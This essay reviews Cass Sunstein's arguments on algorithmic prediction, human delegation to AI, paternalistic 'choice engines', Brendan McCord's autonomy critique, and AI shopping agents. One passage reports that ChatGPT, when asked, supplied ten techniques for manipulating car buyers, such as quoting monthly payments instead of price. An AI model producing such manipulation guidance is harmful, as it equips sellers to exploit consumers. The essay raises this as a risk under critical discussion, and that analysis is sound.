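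Advice can also increase unfairness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, sometimes with an estimate of their risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the chance of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 percent and raised it for poorer ones from 45.8 to 61.2 percent. An accurate estimate would not prevent this if judges treat it as a reason to be lenient with rich defendants and harsh with poor ones.

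### Events that nobody can predict

Even a good algorithm is often wrong about individuals. Of the defendants whom the bail algorithm rated riskiest and judges released, 43.7 percent came back to court. Sunstein stresses that algorithms do better than people across large groups, but their predictions can still be wrong in a particular case. He also argues that some events cannot be predicted at all.

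One of his examples is romance, where Samantha Joel and colleagues found that algorithms struggle to predict from questionnaires whether two strangers will be attracted to each other. Perhaps the algorithms need better data, such as whom each person fell for in the past. But Sunstein also suggests that attraction may depend on things like a smile at the right moment during lunch. Another example is revolutions, for which he relies on the economist Timur Kuran, who argued that people hide their real views and that nobody can see how many others must rebel before a given person will join. Revolutions also depend on who happens to see whom protesting.

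Sunstein's evidence on cultural hits comes from an experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts. About 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 unknown songs and download them. Half of the visitors judged the songs alone. The rest were split into eight groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The same song could be a hit in one group and a flop in another, depending on its early downloads. Quality still mattered, because the songs that people liked best when judging alone rarely did very badly.

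In *Imperfect Oracle*, Sunstein (2025) again argues that AI will never be able to predict everything. Even an AI that forecast as well as the best human experts wouldn't prove him wrong, because a forecaster can give the best possible probabilities and still be very unsure what will happen. Suppose 30 governments each have a 3 percent chance of falling this year. An ideal forecaster would say 3 percent for each and expect about one to fall, without knowing which.

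Some of the limits Sunstein sees in algorithms may weaken with time. He expects algorithms to get better at detecting views that people hide, since internet searches reveal some of them. He also accepts that algorithms can predict hits better once early sales come in. He is firmest about the limit posed by social interactions, because data on who will influence whom don't exist in advance.

Unpredictability alone is a poor reason to keep a decision rather than delegate it to an algorithm, because people can't foresee these events either. Knowing something relevant that the algorithm doesn't is a better reason. Otherwise, under Sunstein's scheme, the approach is to take small, reversible steps, and dating is one of his examples.

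### Do people delegate too little?

An experiment that Sunstein helped to run found that people paid to keep control of their choices, although he has often argued that people would rather not choose. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) analyzed data from 50 people recruited through a University College London website. In each round, participants chose between two shapes. In some rounds the right shape earned them £10, and in others it saved them from losing £10. The outcomes were random, so a guess was worth £5 on average in the rounds with gains.

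In one experiment, participants completed 120 practice rounds and could then hand each choice to an algorithm whose success rate and fee they could see. Delegating was the better option in half of the rounds, but participants delegated in only about 29 percent. They kept the choice in nearly half of the rounds where they should have delegated, and delegated in only about 5 percent of the rounds where they should have kept it. These mistakes cost them about £0.70 a round.

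In the rounds with gains, the average participant had an even chance of delegating when the algorithm was worth £8.15. A free adviser that was right 80 percent of the time would have been worth slightly less than that. Overconfidence explains part of this reluctance to delegate, since participants thought they were right 57 percent of the time. After allowing for overconfidence, the researchers estimated that people would give up £2.50 to keep control over a gain and £3.53 to keep control over a loss. The estimates varied widely between people, especially for losses.

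The researchers also concluded that participants knew they were losing money, because on average they accurately judged how well they had delegated. But individual participants' estimates matched their own results only loosely, with correlations of 0.27 for gains and 0.38 for losses, so many may not have known. An earlier experiment by David Owens and colleagues also provides evidence that people prefer control. Participants in that experiment could bet on their own quiz answers or a partner's, and they gave up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings by betting on themselves too often.

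Choosing between two meaningless shapes is quick and painless, unlike the choices Sunstein thinks are most worth delegating. The experiment therefore complicates his test but doesn't contradict him. If someone values control at £2.50, keeping it isn't simply an error. Officials who ask what citizens would delegate to them should count that value too.

According to *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), earlier work found that people strongly prefer AI that assists them to AI that takes full control, and that trust is the factor most closely related to their willingness to delegate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses a group experiment on delegation after which most participants said they would rather play the game themselves. Large differences in individual earnings may explain this preference.

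In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate, while knowing more about AI had no reliable effect. Whether they delegate too much or too little therefore depends largely on whether those beliefs are correct. People can rely on AI too much. In an example from the bias checklist, pathologists who used an algorithm to tell types of liver cancer apart became less accurate when its prediction was wrong.

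Most studies have measured what people intend or say they do, as *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out, and few have observed them relying on AI for decisions with serious consequences. One exception is the bail research, in which judges overruled more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain.

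## AI choice engines and the dispute over autonomy

Since 2024 Sunstein has proposed what he calls choice engines for consumers. A person tells the system something about herself and what she wants, and it recommends one or more options, which she can refuse, just as a judge can ignore a risk score. A 2024 draft of *Brave New World?* gives the example of someone who wants a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours. A simple algorithm could handle that request, but Sunstein is more interested in how AI could help people who lack information or make predictable mistakes.

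Sunstein wants choice engines to personalize their help because policies aimed at everyone often fail to help the people who need them. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same flaw, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. Such a label could improve the average diet and still do harm if it mostly changes what healthy people eat and makes everyone else ashamed.

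### Buying a car

Sunstein's main example is car buying, where he suspects buyers have present bias, meaning they give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. He cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues in which buyers treated $1.00 of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4 percent a year, as equivalent to 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price.

A hypothetical buyer asks the engine for a mid-size car and tells it how far she drives and how long she keeps her cars. She is leaning toward a gasoline model, but a hybrid that suits her equally well costs $2,000 more and would save her $5,000 in fuel, in today's money. If she is like the buyers in the study, she would value that saving at only $800 to $1,950, so she would pass up the hybrid and end up $3,000 worse off. Sunstein calls such a loss an internality, a cost people impose on their future selves through ignorance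 or bias. The engine would compare the costs for her, rank the hybrid "Best" and the gasoline car "Good", and explain why. She could still buy the gasoline car because she likes how it drives.

An externality is a harm to other people. Suppose an electric car would cost this buyer $1,000 more than the hybrid overall but emit 20 fewer tons of carbon dioxide. At $100 a ton, the figure Sunstein uses for illustration, the electric car would spare other people $2,000 of harm. An engine that counts only the effects on the buyer should rank the hybrid first, while one that also counts harm to others should rank the electric car first. Sunstein suggests that an engine could include harm to others by default, include it only on request, or show both rankings, but he doesn't choose among them. Showing both seems best, since "Best For You" is a misleading label for a car that the engine picked partly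 to reduce harm to others.

Choice engines can also be more or less paternalistic. One might just offer a menu, while a moderately paternalistic one might show an "Are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks, and a highly paternalistic one might block the choice. Sunstein insists on a high degree of freedom because people want different things from a car, but he treats this as a presumption that large enough internalities could overcome.

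For pollution alone, Sunstein accepts the usual economic view that a carbon tax is better than a fuel economy mandate. Mandates may also save drivers money, and savings on fuel made up 84 percent of the $633 billion in benefits that the Obama administration projected from its fuel economy rules. But a mandate also restricts people who know about the savings and would rather have a faster car. A choice engine could, in principle, steer only those who are making a mistake.

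To do that, a choice engine has to distinguish buyers' mistakes from their preferences, and Sunstein acknowledges that the evidence on cars is mixed. Some studies find that buyers respond strongly to gas prices, which suggests that they consider fuel costs. Another found that many people passed up hybrids that would have saved them money, and that no other feature of the cars explained the choice. Sunstein's own trials of ChatGPT don't test whether it can make this distinction. He asked for a mid-size car with good fuel economy and got a list of seven models, which he called "pretty good". Because he had asked for good fuel economy, ChatGPT had no neglect of fuel costs to correct, and it didn't estimate what any of the cars would cost him to run.

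### From saving money to freedom

Sunstein's claims for these engines have grown. The first paper, *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), presented them as a way to save people money or time, or improve their health or safety. *AI, Reducing Internalities and Externalities* (2024) soon added that they could reduce harm to others. The published version of *Brave New World?* (2025) covers engines "authorized or required by law" and claims that they can preserve autonomy while improving welfare. *Liberal AI* (2026) adds that they can respect dignity and concludes that AI could make life "more free".

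That last paper draws on John Stuart Mill and on Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that central planners can't gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Sunstein emphasizes their shared idea that people should choose for themselves because they know their own situation best. In *Brave New Nudge*, a critical essay from the Cosmos Institute, Brendan McCord explains that if the case for freedom depends on the chooser's superior knowledge, it weakens once an engine has better information about her finances, habits and regrets than she does.

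The case for freedom of choice may not weaken as much as McCord suggests. In his abstract, Sunstein also bases freedom of choice on autonomy and dignity, and his engine leaves the final decision to the user. If the engine knows more than the user, that is a reason for it to advise her, but Sunstein would need a further argument to let it overrule her.

### Engines that work against their users

Sunstein describes how choice engines could go wrong. They might rely on crude cues such as age and income, or be biased themselves, since language models show some of the same biases as people. Their designers might also want to exploit customers. He asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, and it supplied ten techniques, such as quoting the monthly payment instead of the price. It added ethical warnings, which he notes a seller could easily ignore.

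Sunstein's book with Oren Bar-Gill, *Algorithmic Harm* (2025), is about this kind of exploitation. In an interview with CHIBE, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania (*Q&A with Dr. Cass Sunstein on new book "Algorithmic Harm"*), he said that personalized algorithms can be great for consumers who are well informed and unbiased, but can do a lot of damage when they identify those who aren't. For example, a seller could find optimistic consumers and offer them a hair restoration product that probably won't work.

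As remedies, Sunstein proposed giving consumers better information and making algorithms more transparent. In *Brave New World?* he also suggests restricting hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than another on offer. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of his book *Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) again calls for legal safeguards. He argued more specifically for a legal right not to be manipulated in a Conversations with Tyler podcast interview, *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025). He defines manipulation as trickery that makes it very hard for people to deliberate. He would start with egregious cases, such as a sale that commits the buyer to monthly payments through a term that is technically visible but hard to find.

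These rules would catch crude abuses. But suppose two cars suit a buyer about equally well, and the engine recommends the one whose maker pays it a $500 commission. The rules would miss this, because neither car is clearly worse and the buyer pays no hidden fee. A fiduciary duty, which requires an adviser to put the client's interests first, would cover it. Sunstein says only that designers of choice engines "may or may not" count as fiduciaries, which leaves a large gap in his protections.

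### When the engine works

McCord objects even to an engine that is honest and accurate. He argues that Sunstein uses only half of Mill's argument. Mill also believed that choosing makes people better at choosing, because mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. A woman who accepts an engine's advice about one car loses little. If she does the same for insurance, investments, medical treatment and jobs over ten years, she will still be free to refuse the advice but may no longer have the judgment to know when she should.

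This process reinforces itself. The better the engine is compared with her, the more reasonable it is to defer, so she practices less and falls further behind. Each step may improve her welfare, and anyone who judged each decision separately would see only success. The law professor Thomas A. Smith makes a similar argument about careers and institutions, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). He adds that some institutions demand reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation, which makes deferring easier.

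McCord thinks Sunstein has read Hayek just as selectively. Much of the knowledge that markets use doesn't exist until people discover it by trying things and living with the results. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) likewise warns that large-scale AI nudging could inhibit this decentralized learning. If people follow choice engines, engines trained on their choices might then have less and less to learn from.

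McCord's other main point is about who defines a bias. Sunstein wants engines to steer people toward what they would choose if they were informed and unbiased. McCord says the engine will therefore decide whether a love of fast cars is a bias or a preference. As a user follows the engine's advice, her tastes may change to match its recommendations, which would then suit her partly because the engine had shaped what she wants.

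The dispute over fuel economy supports McCord. Economists with years of sales data disagree about whether car buyers neglect fuel costs, so a choice engine's designers would have to take a side. Sunstein also concedes that calling present bias a mistake assumes that a person remains the same self over time. That is reasonable, but the designers would have assumed it before the buyer typed anything.

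McCord expects two further harms. People used to deferring to a good engine will be easy victims for a manipulative one. The gap between people who already deliberate well and those who don't will also grow, because the first group will use engines as tools while the second hands over its judgment.

Sunstein had already conceded in his 2012 draft that personalized defaults do not promote learning. McCord makes the broader claim that people lose a general ability to weigh things up, which would matter even to someone who never buys another car.

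### The evidence on lost skill

McCord supports his argument with three studies from 2025. He reports that in a study by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice assignments but 17 percent lower on exams taken without it. Becker and colleagues found that experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. In a study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who knew more about AI were worse at judging their own performance when they used it.

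The student experiment is the closest to McCord's argument, but it shows students failing to develop a skill, whereas McCord mostly worries about adults losing one they already have. The programming study measured speed, not whether anyone had become worse at working alone, and AI tools have improved a great deal since. The study does suggest that people can be badly wrong about whether AI is helping them, which is a problem for a scheme that relies on them to opt out when it isn't.

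None of this is evidence about shopping. A proper test would give some people a choice engine for a year or two, take it away, and compare their choices with those of people who never had one.

The effect would probably vary with the kind of choice. People learn most from decisions that they make often and whose results they see quickly, such as what to cook. Most people choose a pension only a few times and may wait decades to find out how well they chose, so they have little practice to lose. Pensions are also where Sunstein most wants to help. McCord's argument is stronger for careers and medical treatment, where much of deciding is finding out what one cares about.

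### How Sunstein could reply

Sunstein also recognizes a romantic side to Mill. McCord quotes him as writing that the words of *On Liberty* are epistemic but "the music is romantic", and in the podcast interview he said the book was about "finding a path", such as a love affair or a passionate commitment. He has also imagined two versions of a choice engine, Keep It Simple and Tell Me Everything, and suggested letting people pick. Someone who wants to exercise her judgment could pick Tell Me Everything. But he also suggests that AI might set the version by default, based on its guess about what she would choose if informed and unbiased. The engine would then be making a decision that McCord wants people to make themselves.

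In *Nudging and Its Discontents* (2026), Sunstein distinguishes educative nudges, such as labels and reminders, from architectural ones, such as automatic enrollment. McCord's objection is weaker against a choice engine that shows a buyer her fuel costs and lets her rank the options herself.

The rest of the reply is an inference from Sunstein's earlier work. Choosing a refrigerator rarely helps a person work out how she wants to live, and leaving that choice to an engine gives her more time for what she cares about. Deciding what to hand over also takes judgment. Sunstein could treat lost judgment as an internality, since a person who always defers leaves her future self less able to choose. His framework could then include the loss that McCord says it can't represent. McCord would probably still object, because he values governing oneself even when it doesn't lead to better outcomes.

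### Algorithms as thought partners

In the same podcast, Sunstein praised a forthcoming paper by Sendhil Mullainathan on AI and human agency, apparently *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (2025), written with Jens Ludwig, Sophia Pink and Ashesh Rambachan. Mullainathan and his colleagues want algorithms to help people reach "reflective equilibrium", a term they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls and use for what a person would choose after carefully considering all the information available at the time.

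They call that considered choice D\*, call the actual choice D, and define the error as D − D\*. Suppose one worker saves 3 percent of her pay but would save 6 percent on reflection, so her error is −3. Her colleague saves 6 percent but has expensive credit card debt and would save 4 percent on reflection, so his error is +2. Leaving both alone makes sense if errors are close to zero. Nudging everyone to save more makes sense if everyone saves too little, but here it would help her and hurt him. Recommending whatever similar people chose makes sense if their errors average out to zero. Ludwig and colleagues want to allow for errors that differ from person to person.

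Their model is Save More Tomorrow, a savings program in which 286 of 315 employees accepted an offer of help from a financial consultant. Of those who met him, 28 percent raised their savings at once, 56 percent arranged to raise them at their next pay raise and 16 percent chose no increase. An algorithm could hold similar conversations more cheaply, explain confusing terms and warn people about common errors. The researchers had a language model rewrite two credit card offers to make the late fees easier to see, but they didn't test whether people then chose better cards.

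This only partly answers McCord. In a footnote, the researchers write that reflection isn't necessary as long as the choice comes close to what reflection would have produced. A thought partner could therefore do most of the thinking. As an imperfect test of success, the researchers propose showing some users new framings and suggestions and checking whether their choices stay the same. Someone who had come to want whatever her engine recommends might pass that test easily.

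Their idea of using algorithms as trainers is a better answer. They describe a randomized trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers. The training included a simulator that put officers in ambiguous situations and pointed out errors in their decisions. The training reduced both non-lethal use of force and discretionary arrests for minor offenses by 23 percent. The simulator was only part of the program, so its contribution is unclear. Still, the officers made better decisions on the job, where they had no simulator to consult. A choice engine could use the same method by having a buyer rank the cars herself before showing her which costs she had missed.

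### Agents that buy things

Companies now sell AI that can act for users as well as advise them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported on December 2 that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents, initially limited to a $100 plan, to people who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Meta and a startup called Instinct offer similar agents.

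When a choice engine recommends a car, the user has to act to get it. A pension default takes effect if she does nothing, but it decides only one matter, and she can usually change it later. An agent with standing permission to buy can make decisions she doesn't know have come up. She can set limits in advance or try to undo a purchase afterwards, though she may not be able to get a refund on a cheap flight. If the agent has to ask before every payment, it becomes a choice engine and saves her less time.

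McCord's objection is stronger against agents than against choice engines, whose users at least look at the recommendation and accept it. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* similarly compares flight instruments that suggested corrections to pilots with autopilots that carried them out.

Sellers can now also try to influence buyers' AI agents. Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, analyzed more than six million listings on the online marketplace Etsy. After ChatGPT's release, the listings contained more information that a machine could use to predict which products an AI agent would select. The increase was 0.143 bits out of a possible 0.355, while a study with human readers found little or no change for them. Buyers may benefit if clearer listings help agents find the right product. But Sunstein defines manipulation as interference with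 people's deliberation, so his proposed right against manipulation might not protect a buyer when a seller tricks her agent.

Sunstein doesn't seem to have commented on AI shopping agents. His closest work is on predictive shopping, where most people in his survey disapproved of automatic enrollment. Many shoppers are still uneasy about handing over control, according to Bartholomew (2026). In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher propose making it easy for users to switch providers. They also want every agent to have an off button for purchases with personal or political meaning, such as a gift or anything affected by a boycott. The off button would fit Sunstein's view that people should be able to choose when to choose, but it only helps users who realize beforehand that a purchase matters to them.
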